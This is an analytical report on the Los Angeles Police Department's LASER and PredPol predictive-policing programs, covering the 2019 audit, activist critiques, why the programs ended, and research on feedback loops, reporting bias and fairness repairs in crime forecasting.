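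That same month, the department stopped issuing its lists of offenders and told divisions to stop entering people in the database. The public did not learn of this until the audit came out seven months later. Jamie Garcia, a coalition organizer, told MuckRock that she had not known about the suspension. The hearing probably prompted it, although commanders may also have wanted to fix the program before the auditors examined it. The auditors' findings cannot have been the reason, because the suspension came before the audit.

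### What the auditors found

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General presented its review on March 12, 2019. The offender database listed 637 people; the department had marked 234 as active and 403 as inactive. Officers changed a person's status by ticking or clearing a box, but the database did not record when, so the auditors could not tell how long anyone had been on the list.

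Detailed scores were available for only 255 of the 637 people. Of those, 112 (44 percent) had at most one arrest for a violent crime, including 34 who had none. About half had no arrest involving a gun. The 44 percent figure covers only the 255, though news coverage often applied it to the whole list.

The figure is uncertain even for the 255. The auditors estimated arrests by dividing each person's points for violent crime by five. That works under the 2017 rules, but the original rules gave a flat five points however many such arrests a person had, so someone with six would appear to have one. The 2017 rules also ignored older arrests. Some of the 112 may therefore have had more arrests for violent crime than the auditors estimated.

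The audit found that 112 people in the database had a total score of zero. The auditors apparently attributed this to some divisions skipping the scoring and listing people whom detectives or patrol officers recommended. Five of the eight divisions they visited took such informal referrals, and three included people whose only arrests were for property crimes.

Police often did little about the people they had listed. Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no updates. When officers recorded an attempt to find someone or check on their parole or probation, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. Newton, where LASER began, gave the auditors only four offender bulletins and said it had not distributed any to officers. The auditors thought some divisions had stopped distributing bulletins because of community complaints.

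The figures for patrol time were also unreliable. The department recorded 138,498 hours of police presence in LASER zones in 2018, but 51 percent of those hours came from empty parked cars. Three divisions had drawn a zone around a police facility, so cars parked there counted as patrols. The department argued that even an empty police car can deter crime. Without the parked cars, police presence came to 4.6 hours a day in each zone, including about half an hour of activity that officers started themselves, such as stops.

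From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones and 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than the surrounding area in seven divisions and the same or worse in six. The auditors warned against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers, which do not control for anything else that affects crime.

For PredPol, the auditors examined 24,247 visits to marked squares in January 2019. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute, and 56 percent lasted 30 seconds or less, so most of the visits were probably officers driving through. The two squares with the most recorded time both contained police facilities. The department's two systems for tracking time in the squares also gave very different totals. For the Devonshire division, one system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other recorded 901. For Harbor, the first system recorded 9 hours and the second 373.

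Despite all this, the auditors recommended repairing the programs rather than ending them. If the department kept singling out individuals, the auditors wanted it to write rules for choosing them, set no minimum number of names, and give people a way to learn that they were on the list and appeal. They also advised the department to seek independent evaluations and stop drawing zones around its own stations. The department was already planning a new version of the offender program that would stop assigning points for gang membership and police contacts, and the auditors called this proactive approach encouraging. In its response to the audit, the coalition told the LAPD to stop legitimizing harmful programs by trying to reform them. Garcia objected that the audit did not consider the programs' effect on people's rights.

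### Where the coalition's figures differ

The coalition's account of the harm is much worse than the auditors', and the two sets of figures appear to contradict each other.

| | The coalition | The 2019 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black people on the list | Nearly half | 30.9 percent |
| People with little or no record | One fifth had no prior arrests or police contact | 112 of 637 had zero points |
| Deaths and use of force | Police killed six people in or around LASER zones in six months of 2016 | One minor use of force connected to LASER |
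| Evictions and displacement | Data-driven policing helps push poor people out | Evictions generally did not appear in the records |

The coalition's first three figures come from its LPE Project essay, *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*. The two sides' figures for race may differ because they counted different people. After removing a duplicate, the auditors looked up the race of the 233 active people and left out the 403 inactive ones. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Shakeer Rahman said the coalition's race figure came from its research in public records.

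If the coalition's figure describes the whole database, both numbers would be correct as long as between 53 and 60 percent of the inactive people were Black. This is possible because LASER reached South Los Angeles years before it reached most of the Westside and the San Fernando Valley, so earlier lists would have drawn more heavily on the city's historically Black neighborhoods. The department also failed to transfer some records from before 2017 to the database, so the coalition may have counted people whose records the auditors never saw.

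The two sides also compared the list with different groups. The coalition used the city's population, which is less than a tenth Black. The auditors used people arrested for violent crime, 34 percent of whom were Black, and concluded that the list roughly matched. Even the auditors' lower figure is more than three times the Black share of the population. Whether arrests are a fair standard depends on how police make them, which the auditors did not examine.

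The coalition's claim about prior records goes further than the audit supports. If "one fifth" refers to the 112 people with zero points, about 18 percent of the database, the coalition is treating a missing score as a clean record. Some of those people may have had long records that nobody had added up. The missing scores are still a serious problem because the department could not show why those people were on the list.

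The figures on deaths measure different things. The auditors checked whether police had used force against any of the 637 listed people because of their place on the list. They found one case, which fell below the department's most serious category. The coalition counted six people whom police killed in certain places, whether or not they were on the list. Khan argues that LASER zones made encounters more dangerous because officers arrived expecting a threat. He cites Grechario Mack, whom police killed in a shopping mall that was part of a zone.

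Khan's explanation is plausible, but six deaths are not enough to establish it. Police drew the zones where gun crime was highest, and police shootings might have been more common there anyway. Testing the explanation would require comparing deaths in the zones before and after the program began, or with deaths in similar places that had no zone. The audit made neither comparison, so the single use of force it reported is no reason to think the zones were safe.

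The disagreement about evictions is partly about what counts as a LASER eviction. LAPD guidance listed eviction as a possible response to a problem location, but the auditors found that such actions generally did not appear in the database. Most of the 766 entries described patrols or conversations with business owners. An eviction case that a landlord or the City Attorney brought after police complaints might never have appeared in the database as a LASER activity.

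The coalition's 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, looked at displacement more broadly. WRAP (2021), which published an introduction to the report, describes it as an analysis of how policing, surveillance and property development together harm poor communities. Melendez writes in *Building Power Against the Stalker State* that the report also covers the Citywide Nuisance Abatement Program, through which the city acts against properties it associates with crime. The report's claim is about several programs together, and it does not give the number of evictions due to LASER. But the auditors were too quick to conclude that police had not targeted places where people live. Their own appendix lists an apartment, three shelters and two homeless encampments among the targeted locations, and police can push someone out of an encampment without an eviction case.

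### Why LASER ended

In March 2019, the department still planned to bring back a revised offender program. Four weeks later, it dropped both parts of LASER. Chief Michel Moore told the commissioners in a memo on April 5 that officers would stop using the bulletins and go back to older methods, such as keeping track of people on parole or just out of jail.

The zones were still in place when the commission met on April 9. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not "push the pause button" on its location-based tools until it had fixed them. Moore replied that dropping PredPol entirely would put officers at a disadvantage. Protesters disrupted several speakers, and many residents demanded an end to all the programs. The next day, Moore and other leaders decided to end LASER altogether.

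The officials gave different reasons. In the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the department's spokesman said the data were inconsistent and needed another look. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said the decision recognized that the programs had "eroded public trust" and thanked those who had raised concerns. In LA CAN's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, Moore mentioned criticism and doubts about whether the program "truly was fair or unbiased" when he explained the end of the bulletins.

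On April 9, Moore told the commission that the data programs had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years. He did not say that LASER had failed to reduce crime. The lack of proof that it worked mattered mainly because it left him with little to say in its defense. The only evaluations were the designers' studies of Newton in 2011 and 2012, and the department's newer data were too poor to replace them.

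A lack of money may have contributed to the end of LASER, though nobody cited it as a reason. The two federal grants came to $899,959, and by September 2018 the department had spent all but about $400. Most of the officers and analysts who ran the program were on the payroll anyway, but the department would have needed another source of money for any outside research or new equipment.

The coalition says that without its work, LASER would have spread to all 21 divisions by 2020. The evidence supports this better than most claims about the effects of protest. Kato had announced the same expansion before the campaign reached the commission, and the audit lists five divisions due to join in 2019. The department changed course only after the coalition obtained the documents, published its report and asked for a review. The American Civil Liberties Union and a sympathetic commissioner also helped.

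The audit probably determined when the program ended and what reason officials gave. Moore could cite bad data as the reason for dropping the program without conceding the coalition's view that it was racist. But the auditors had proposed repairs, not an end to the program, so their report alone does not explain why the department dropped it entirely. Continued protest and the commissioners' impatience are the most likely reasons.

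### Why PredPol survived for another year

PredPol was easier to defend than LASER because it did not name individuals. Moore and his deputies repeatedly pointed out that it only forecast the locations of property crimes. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019) reported that they brought the commission a list of reforms on October 15, 2019. The department would create a unit to oversee its crime strategies, write a manual, consult community groups before adopting new data programs and publish regular statistics. Officers would also stop logging the time they spent in PredPol's squares, which ended one of the two conflicting records without settling which was right.

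The coalition brought a letter from more than 400 academics rejecting the research behind PredPol. Khan told the crowd that there was "no kinder, gentler predictive policing system". After disruptions during public comment, the commission moved into closed session and an officer declared an unlawful assembly. The commissioners then returned without the public and voted 3-0 to accept the changes. Bonner, who had asked for a pause in April, said the focus on greater oversight encouraged him.

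A fourth commissioner, Sandra Figueroa-Villa, had recused herself. Her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from PredPol's maker in 2014, when the company wanted to expand its work with the LAPD. She said she took the money at the mayor's request. The coalition called this a clear conflict of interest and demanded that the commission annul the vote.

PredPol was still running on March 9, 2020, when Khan (2020) wrote to the commission again. By then the coalition could quote Jamie McBride of the police officers' union, who had just told a television station that predictive policing didn't work and that even the stupidest criminal would notice it and go elsewhere.

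The LAPD dropped PredPol five weeks later, as the pandemic hit the city's finances. In an April 15 memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, the department said it would stop using the program immediately, citing a freeze on new contracts and the mayor's orders to cut spending. Moore told the commission on April 21 that he could not justify spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020), he still considered its underlying principles valid and would look at other ways for analysts to find crime. That same week, the department published its new framework for data-informed policing.

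Khan rejected Moore's explanation and credited the community's organizing. Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) argued that neither activists nor oversight had ended the program. Moore and Khan both had reasons to tell the story as they did, since a police chief gains little by admitting that protesters forced a decision, and an activist group needs victories to show its members.

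The timing is consistent with Moore's explanation. Protest was already intense in October, when the commission sided with the department, and it was the budget that changed between then and April. But a budget crisis does not explain why a department with about 9,000 members chose to cut this program in particular. The software had no proven benefit, the officers' union mocked it, and every meeting about it brought more protest, so Moore had very little to lose by dropping it. The campaign had probably made PredPol less worth keeping, even if it did not force the decision in April.

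### The free software that cost too much

The 2019 audit seems to undermine Moore's explanation. It states that PredPol's maker was providing the software to the department for free, but a year later Moore cited costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

He may have been counting indirect costs. The department displayed PredPol's results in Palantir, the same database software it used for LASER, and the auditors could not separate PredPol's share of that bill. The October reforms also required a manual, training and regular reports. But the department used Palantir for many other purposes and would have kept paying for it without PredPol, and most of the work on the manual was finished by April.

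More likely, the free arrangement was ending. Moore spoke of "cost projections", which suggests money the department had not yet spent, and the memo referred to a freeze on new contracts. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that the department was letting a nine-year agreement with PredPol expire. If the company wanted payment under a new agreement, both the audit and Moore were right. A draft contract or price quote from early 2020 would show whether it did.

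This reading makes the budget explanation more believable, but it also suggests that the department placed little value on the forecasts. The department had used them while they were free and declined to pay for them when money was short. Moore said his analysts had similar tools that could do the work for the time being.

### Departments that quit without a campaign

Other police departments dropped PredPol for reasons unrelated to protest. Police in Palo Alto, California, tried it from 2013 to 2015 and did not find it particularly effective, a spokeswoman told the Palo Alto Daily Post in *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software*. Neighboring Mountain View spent more than $60,000 on it between 2013 and 2018 and called the results mixed. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said they learned nothing new from it, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by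 the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. A police captain in Plainfield, New Jersey, told The Markup that his department got rid of the software because officers hardly used it.

These places were smaller, with less crime to forecast and less reason to keep paying. Their police also had no stake in PredPol, whereas the LAPD had helped develop it and had promoted it for years. Still, the pattern suggests that Los Angeles would probably have dropped it eventually, even without the coalition. The LAPD kept it longer than Palo Alto or Mountain View did, despite far more opposition.

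LASER has no similar comparison. It was the department's own program, so it had no contract to expire, and it was spreading to new divisions when the campaign began. The closest equivalent, Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence, also ended, but activists there had also obtained and publicized records. No large department is known to have built such a list and given it up without facing organized opposition.

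## Biased crime data and how far a technical repair goes

When Chief Moore ended LASER's offender bulletins in April 2019, he mentioned doubts about whether the program was fair or unbiased. The usual argument behind such doubts is that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happens, so software trained on them forecasts more crime in the places officers already watch. Officers then go to those places, find more crime and record it, which raises the next forecast. This feedback loop would make the bias in the records grow over time.

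*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a comparison of crimes with earthquakes, the original subject of PredPol's formula. Seismographs are everywhere, so scientists detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police learn of a crime only if an officer comes across it or someone reports it.

### Records that follow the police

The clearest evidence that crime records reflect police attention comes from drug enforcement. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that after New York's police began cracking down on minor offenses in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Officers also shifted from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing. Annual arrests by the housing police rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana smoking is very unlikely to have grown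 twentyfold and moved to the housing projects, but software trained on the 2003 records would have forecast drug crime there.

Reports from the public are uneven too. Isaac cites survey research in which victims reported only about 40 percent of nonlethal violent crimes and 32 percent of property crimes. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighborhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer 911 calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Missing calls would lower the forecasts for those neighborhoods, whereas heavy drug enforcement would raise them.

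In 2016, William Isaac and the statistician Kristian Lum tested the argument by comparing police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other parts of the city. Lum and Isaac made their estimate by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the census. They found that the police records were a poor guide to where people used drugs.

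Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records to see which squares it would mark. The Markup (2021) reports that the formula would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* points out that Oakland's police already sent officers to these neighborhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find additional crime in the marked squares, the formula marked those squares more and more often.

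Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where she worked. One was that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of users' homes is the wrong comparison. She replied that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. Another was that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum said the study used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police, so they can be used to check police records.

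That is a good reason to use drug crimes, but it also made the test unusually hard for the software to pass. Police mostly learn of drug possession by looking for it, while a car owner will usually notice a theft. Los Angeles used PredPol for burglaries and vehicle crimes, so the Oakland simulation is weak evidence about the squares it flagged for officers there. The argument about biased data fits LASER better, because only officers could create the contacts that raised a person's score.

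### Why one district ends up with all the patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a feedback loop can distort patrols even when officers record crime without any bias. Their model has one officer, two districts called A and B, and an urn of balls that stand for past crime records. Each ball has the label A or B. Every day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district on the label.
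2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A or λ_B in district B. These are the true crime rates.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball with that district's label goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The urn fails to achieve this even when both districts have the same crime rate. Suppose it starts with 600 balls for A and 400 for B because police used to patrol A more. A's share of the balls will eventually settle at a random value from a beta distribution with parameters 600 and 400. That value averages 60 percent and is usually within about two percentage points of it. The old imbalance therefore persists, and further patrols don't reveal that the crime rates are equal.

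If the crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let x be A's share of the balls. A new A ball requires the officer to visit A and find a crime there, which happens with probability xλ_A. The same reasoning for B gives (1 − x)λ_B. When a new ball does go into the urn, the probability that it is an A ball is therefore

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. A has 10/21 of the crime, so it should get 47.6 percent of the patrols. Here is what the formula gives for different values of x:

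| A's share of the balls | Probability that the next new ball is A |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 47.6% | 45.2% |
| 20% | 18.5% |

The number on the right is always lower, so new balls keep pulling A's share down. When the urn is evenly split, 47.6 percent of new balls are A's, which is the correct proportion, but A's share keeps falling past that level. B's slightly higher crime brings it extra visits, and those visits find more crime, so the model counts the same small difference repeatedly. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols with probability 1.

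This proof is about the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls for each district and the officer makes one visit a day, a rough calculation suggests that A's share would take almost 8,000 years to fall from a half to a third. With a police force making 1,000 visits a day, the same fall would take about eight years.

Larger differences in crime and dropping old records both speed this up. In a simulation with Oakland's drug data, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They compared the two districts with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated true crime rates, the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving essentially all of them.

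The example above counts only crimes that the officer found. Residents also report crimes, and they can do so in a district with no patrols. If reports and crimes found by officers count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A 46.4 percent of patrols. The correct figure is 47.6 percent, so accurate reports remove most of the error, but not all. The researchers also simulated PredPol's own formula on the Oakland data, and that formula still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reports.

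### How the repair works

Ensign and colleagues fix the urn with one extra step. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball has the other district's label. A crime found in A therefore enters the records with probability 1 − x, which is B's share of the balls, and a crime found in B enters with probability x. The chances of adding each kind of ball on a given day become

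- A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
- B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both expressions contain x(1 − x), which cancels when one is divided by the other. That leaves a ratio of λ_A to λ_B, or 10 to 11 in the example. New balls arrive in this ratio no matter what is in the urn, so A's share moves toward 47.6 percent and stays there.

Suppose A starts with 90 percent of the balls. To keep the arithmetic simple, this table holds that share fixed for 1,000 days:

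| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Probability of keeping each find | 10% | 90% |
| Finds kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

Without the repair, A would appear to have about eight times as much crime as B. With it, the two numbers are in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

The repair throws away more than 80 percent of the finds in this example. A department could keep them all by weighting each find by one divided by the probability of a patrol in that district. The 90 crimes in A would then count as 100 and the 11 in B as 110, the same ratio that the repair produces. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview some groups more often than others. Both methods change only the software's input data, so a department could use either without access to the vendor's code.

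The repair depends on conditions that real police departments may not meet. Every district needs some patrols, because officers who never visit a place discover no incidents there to reweight. Ensign and colleagues met this condition by sending officers to districts at random, with probability proportional to predicted crime. PredPol marked only the 20 highest-ranked squares in each division, so a square just below the cutoff got no directed patrols.

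The repair also works only if officers behave the same way everywhere. Suppose officers in A stop and search so many people that they find a crime on 20 percent of visits instead of 10. The repaired urn would then settle at a ratio of 20 to 11, giving A 64.5 percent of the patrols. The repair corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime rates, and they note considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

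### Forecasts based on victims' reports

In reply to the Oakland study, PredPol's developers said their software did not use the kind of data that causes the loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report that the company excluded drug offenses, traffic citations and arrests. The company relied instead on crimes that victims mostly report themselves, and a police car on the street does not make residents report more burglaries. The developers also expected patrols to deter crime rather than uncover it. Akpinar and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh trial of other forecasting software in which officers made just four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols.

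Evidence from real PredPol squares partly supports this reply. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, its police added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes the forecasts covered, and officers began receiving a different set of squares. The software kept computing the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare similar squares that officers did and did not receive. Serious property and violent crime was almost 30 percent lower in the squares they received, while calls about gunshots went up. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents also increased.

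The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent burglaries, burglary reports fall and so does the forecast, which could send officers away from a place where they are helping. If officers mainly record offenses that nobody else would have reported, the forecast rises. PredPol's choice of data made a runaway loop less likely, but the jurisdiction Jabri studied also used calls about gunshots, which increased where officers patrolled.

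Victims' reports can be biased even without a feedback loop. Lum had made this point in the HRDAG answers, and Akpinar and colleagues tested it with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents that asked whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 urban districts.

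The researchers simulated six years of crime with a model similar to PredPol's, removed the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained the same type of model on the rest. For each day, they compared the 50 one-kilometer squares the model selected for their high predicted crime with the 50 that truly had the highest expected crime. In Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported crimes, the model selected only 20.4 percent as many hot spots as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 percent did, it selected 126.1 percent as many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it.

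Replacing PredPol with a simple moving average of past crimes would not have helped, because it produced similar errors. Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots in most districts more accurate, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares within a district. Fixing that would require a reporting rate for every square, and so a separate survey in each of hundreds of tiny areas. Existing surveys are harder to use here because they usually record where victims live rather than where the crime happened.

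This is a strong objection to treating victims' reports as neutral, but it does not show that using those reports leads to more policing of poor or minority neighborhoods. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, got too few hot spots, while the districts that got too many included middle-class and working-class areas. The researchers found no simple relationship between these errors and wealth. They also cite a US study in which Black victims of assaults by Black offenders were more likely to report them than victims in any other racial pairing. In an American city, unequal reporting could send too many or too few officers to a Black neighborhood.

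### Who received the patrols and arrests

PredPol's formula did not use race. According to The Markup, the company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. In a segregated city, however, address correlates strongly with race. The Markup examined forecasts the company had produced and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

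The Markup's analysis is better evidence of where PredPol directed police than the Oakland simulation is. It cannot show whether the forecasts were wrong, because neighborhoods may differ both in how much crime they have and in how much of it people report. Residents of the squares PredPol marked get the extra patrols whether or not the forecasts were right.

Unequal patrols might not lead to unequal arrests. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, whose founders include Brantingham and Mohler. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the squares to patrol and days when an analyst did. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66 percent of arrests on the analyst's days and 67 percent on the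 algorithm's. The total number of arrests in each division did not differ significantly either.

Arrests roughly doubled inside the marked squares. The algorithm's squares also had more crime, so the researchers compared arrests with reported crimes. The algorithm's figures for North Hollywood are adjusted for its fewer days there.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's squares | Arrests, algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
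|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Officers made no more arrests per crime in the algorithm's squares, and in Foothill they made significantly fewer, but the total number of arrests in those squares still rose. In Southwest's squares, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six. The change in the racial makeup of arrests across the three divisions was not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate shift.

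The trial also could not show whether PredPol creates a feedback loop. The two conditions alternated from day to day in the same divisions and used the same crime records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, the analyst's maps would have been distorted too, and the comparison would not have revealed it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have enough data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and that they could not say whether the arrests in both conditions were biased to begin with.

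Jabri's results are less reassuring. In the squares officers received from PredPol, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but there was no comparable drop for Black people. The evidence for this disparity was weak for the squares alone and stronger when the surrounding area was included. Arrests arising from traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, were also disproportionately of Black people.

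The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues compared squares chosen by an algorithm with squares chosen by an analyst, while Jabri compared squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they were not. The software may be no more biased than the analyst it replaces, even if patrols directed by either one widen racial gaps in arrests. This is a reason to examine the patrols as well as how the squares are chosen.

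### A penalty for unequal patrols

Mohler and other researchers later proposed changing PredPol's formula to make its forecasts fairer. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe the method as a penalized likelihood that incorporates demographic parity, meaning equal treatment of demographic groups. A standard model chooses the parameters that make the recorded crimes most probable. A penalized model instead maximizes

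log-likelihood − γ × gap

where

- the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the recorded crimes
- the gap measures how unequally the resulting patrols fall on different groups
- γ determines how much the gap matters compared with the fit.

Setting γ to zero gives the original model, and raising it trades some accuracy for more equal patrols. Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of a city's residents but lives in neighborhoods that get 50 percent of the patrols. If parity means patrols in proportion to population, a high enough γ would bring those neighborhoods' share of patrols close to 30 percent.

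Whether the equal map is really less accurate depends on how much crime those neighborhoods actually have. If they have half the city's crime, the equal map will miss some of it. If they have 30 percent and biased records exaggerate it, the equal map is more accurate, but a test against those same records would rate it as worse. The trade-off that Mohler and the other researchers found is therefore partly between equality and agreement with the police's own data. A department cannot tell from those data how much real accuracy it is giving up.

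### Compared with ordinary hot-spot policing

Much of this research compares predictive policing with an ideal distribution of officers, but a city that drops PredPol is more likely to replace it with a map of past crimes, which has biases of its own. In a simulation of Baltimore published in February 2026, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's formula with two kinds of smoothed hot-spot map. One used the past month of crime data, as hot-spot policing often does, and the other used a longer history, starting with one year of data.

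Each simulation covered 300 days starting on January 1, 2019. The researchers varied whether the city had 40 or 400 officers, whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and whether the data included reports from residents or only crimes that officers detected. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. For every neighborhood, they compared its share of officers with its share of recorded crime, then calculated the average difference between Black and White neighborhoods.

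By this measure, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in six of the eight settings, and in seven it put officers where they would detect the largest share of crimes. But its lead shrank as the simulations went on, and by the last day the map with the longer history was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol distributed officers across neighborhoods more unequally over time in all eight settings, the one-month map in six, and the longer one in three. On most measures, PredPol also became biased faster, so its advantage might disappear in a longer simulation.

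The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the researchers included. PredPol shifted officers toward Black neighborhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but usually toward White ones, such as Canton and Mount Vernon, when it covered all recorded crimes. The software therefore does not always shift officers toward Black neighborhoods, contrary to a common assumption, though those neighborhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

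The study has serious limits. It treats Baltimore's crime records as a complete count of crime, so it cannot show bias already in those records. It assumes that residents of every neighborhood report 40 percent of crimes, which leaves out the uneven reporting that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. It also assumes that patrols never deter crime and that a single officer has a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in a neighborhood, even a burglary. These last two assumptions probably make the feedback loop stronger than it would be with real burglary reports.

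Even so, the results weaken the case for banning predictive software because of feedback alone. Hot-spot maps had the same problem, and often a larger racial gap. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation that suggests why. When researchers led by Chapman applied PredPol to crimes scattered at random, hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days. None appeared when the researchers removed the feedback from patrols. Any method that concentrates a few officers in a few places and learns from what they find could produce a feedback loop.

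### What a successful repair would settle

If the repair worked as well in a city as it does in the urn model, it would answer the criticism that predictive software amplifies its own mistakes. But a department would need to know where its officers had been, and the LAPD's conflicting records of the time officers spent in PredPol's squares would not have been good enough.

The repair would not reveal crimes that nobody reported. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas with similar crime records to find places where reporting looks unusual. According to the paper, spotting such a difference is not the same as estimating the missing crime. An auditor could use the method to decide where to survey residents. But Akpinar and colleagues say a full correction needs the reporting rate for every square, which the method would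 not supply.

Some disagreements would remain even with perfect data. In Baltimore, the choice between counting assaults and counting all crimes often changed which neighborhoods gained officers, and neither option is a statistical error. Someone has to decide whether a stolen car should count as much as a shooting. The repairs also aim at different kinds of fairness. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each district's share of crime, while demographic parity limits differences between groups regardless of crime. If crime rates differ between neighborhoods, a city may be unable to achieve both.

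*Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) argues that a fairness formula for bail scores covers what goes into the software and what comes out, but not what a judge does with the score. Similarly, a repaired map can send a district its proportionate share of officers, but it does not affect whom they stop or search there. The repair would also leave the coalition's objection in place, because the coalition does not accept that a district with a tenth of the crime should get a tenth of the police.

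## Whether an accurate and fair tool would still do harm

The coalition's objection to proportionate policing does not depend on errors in the data, so it would apply even to a flawless forecast. The argument has three steps:

1. A forecast has no effect until police act on it, which they do by stopping, searching and arresting people.
2. These actions injure the people they fall on.
3. A more precise forecast therefore directs the injury better but does not remove it.

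Peter Salib, who is outside the abolitionist movement and wants to keep predictive tools, also accepts the second step. His *Abolition by Algorithm* cites research linking contact with the criminal system to unemployment, broken families and early death.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast gives only probabilities, so much of the harm falls on people who have done nothing. Matthew Harwood and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist "predictive policing" technology* (2020), point out that innocent people who live in or walk through an area the tool correctly flags still face more questioning and frisking. People there also face arrest for offenses like marijuana possession, which police seldom pursue in richer areas.

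The third step is true but leaves out how much precision could help. Suppose a department lists 100 people who each have a 20 percent chance of involvement in a shooting next year, and officers stop each of them ten times. A more precise tool lists 25 people who each have an 80 percent chance. On average, 20 people on either list would go on to be involved in a shooting.

| | Original list | Sharper list, same stops per person | Sharper list, same total stops |
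|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Stops per person | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Total stops | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Stops of people who would not be involved | 800 | 50 | 200 |

A reformer can fairly call a drop from 800 of these stops to 50 a huge improvement, but the department achieves it only if it makes fewer stops overall. If it still has officers to keep busy, the 25 people on the more accurate list get 40 stops each. LASER was closer to this second case because it required at least 12 names per division, so a better score would have changed the names without shortening the list.

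### What LASER was meant to do

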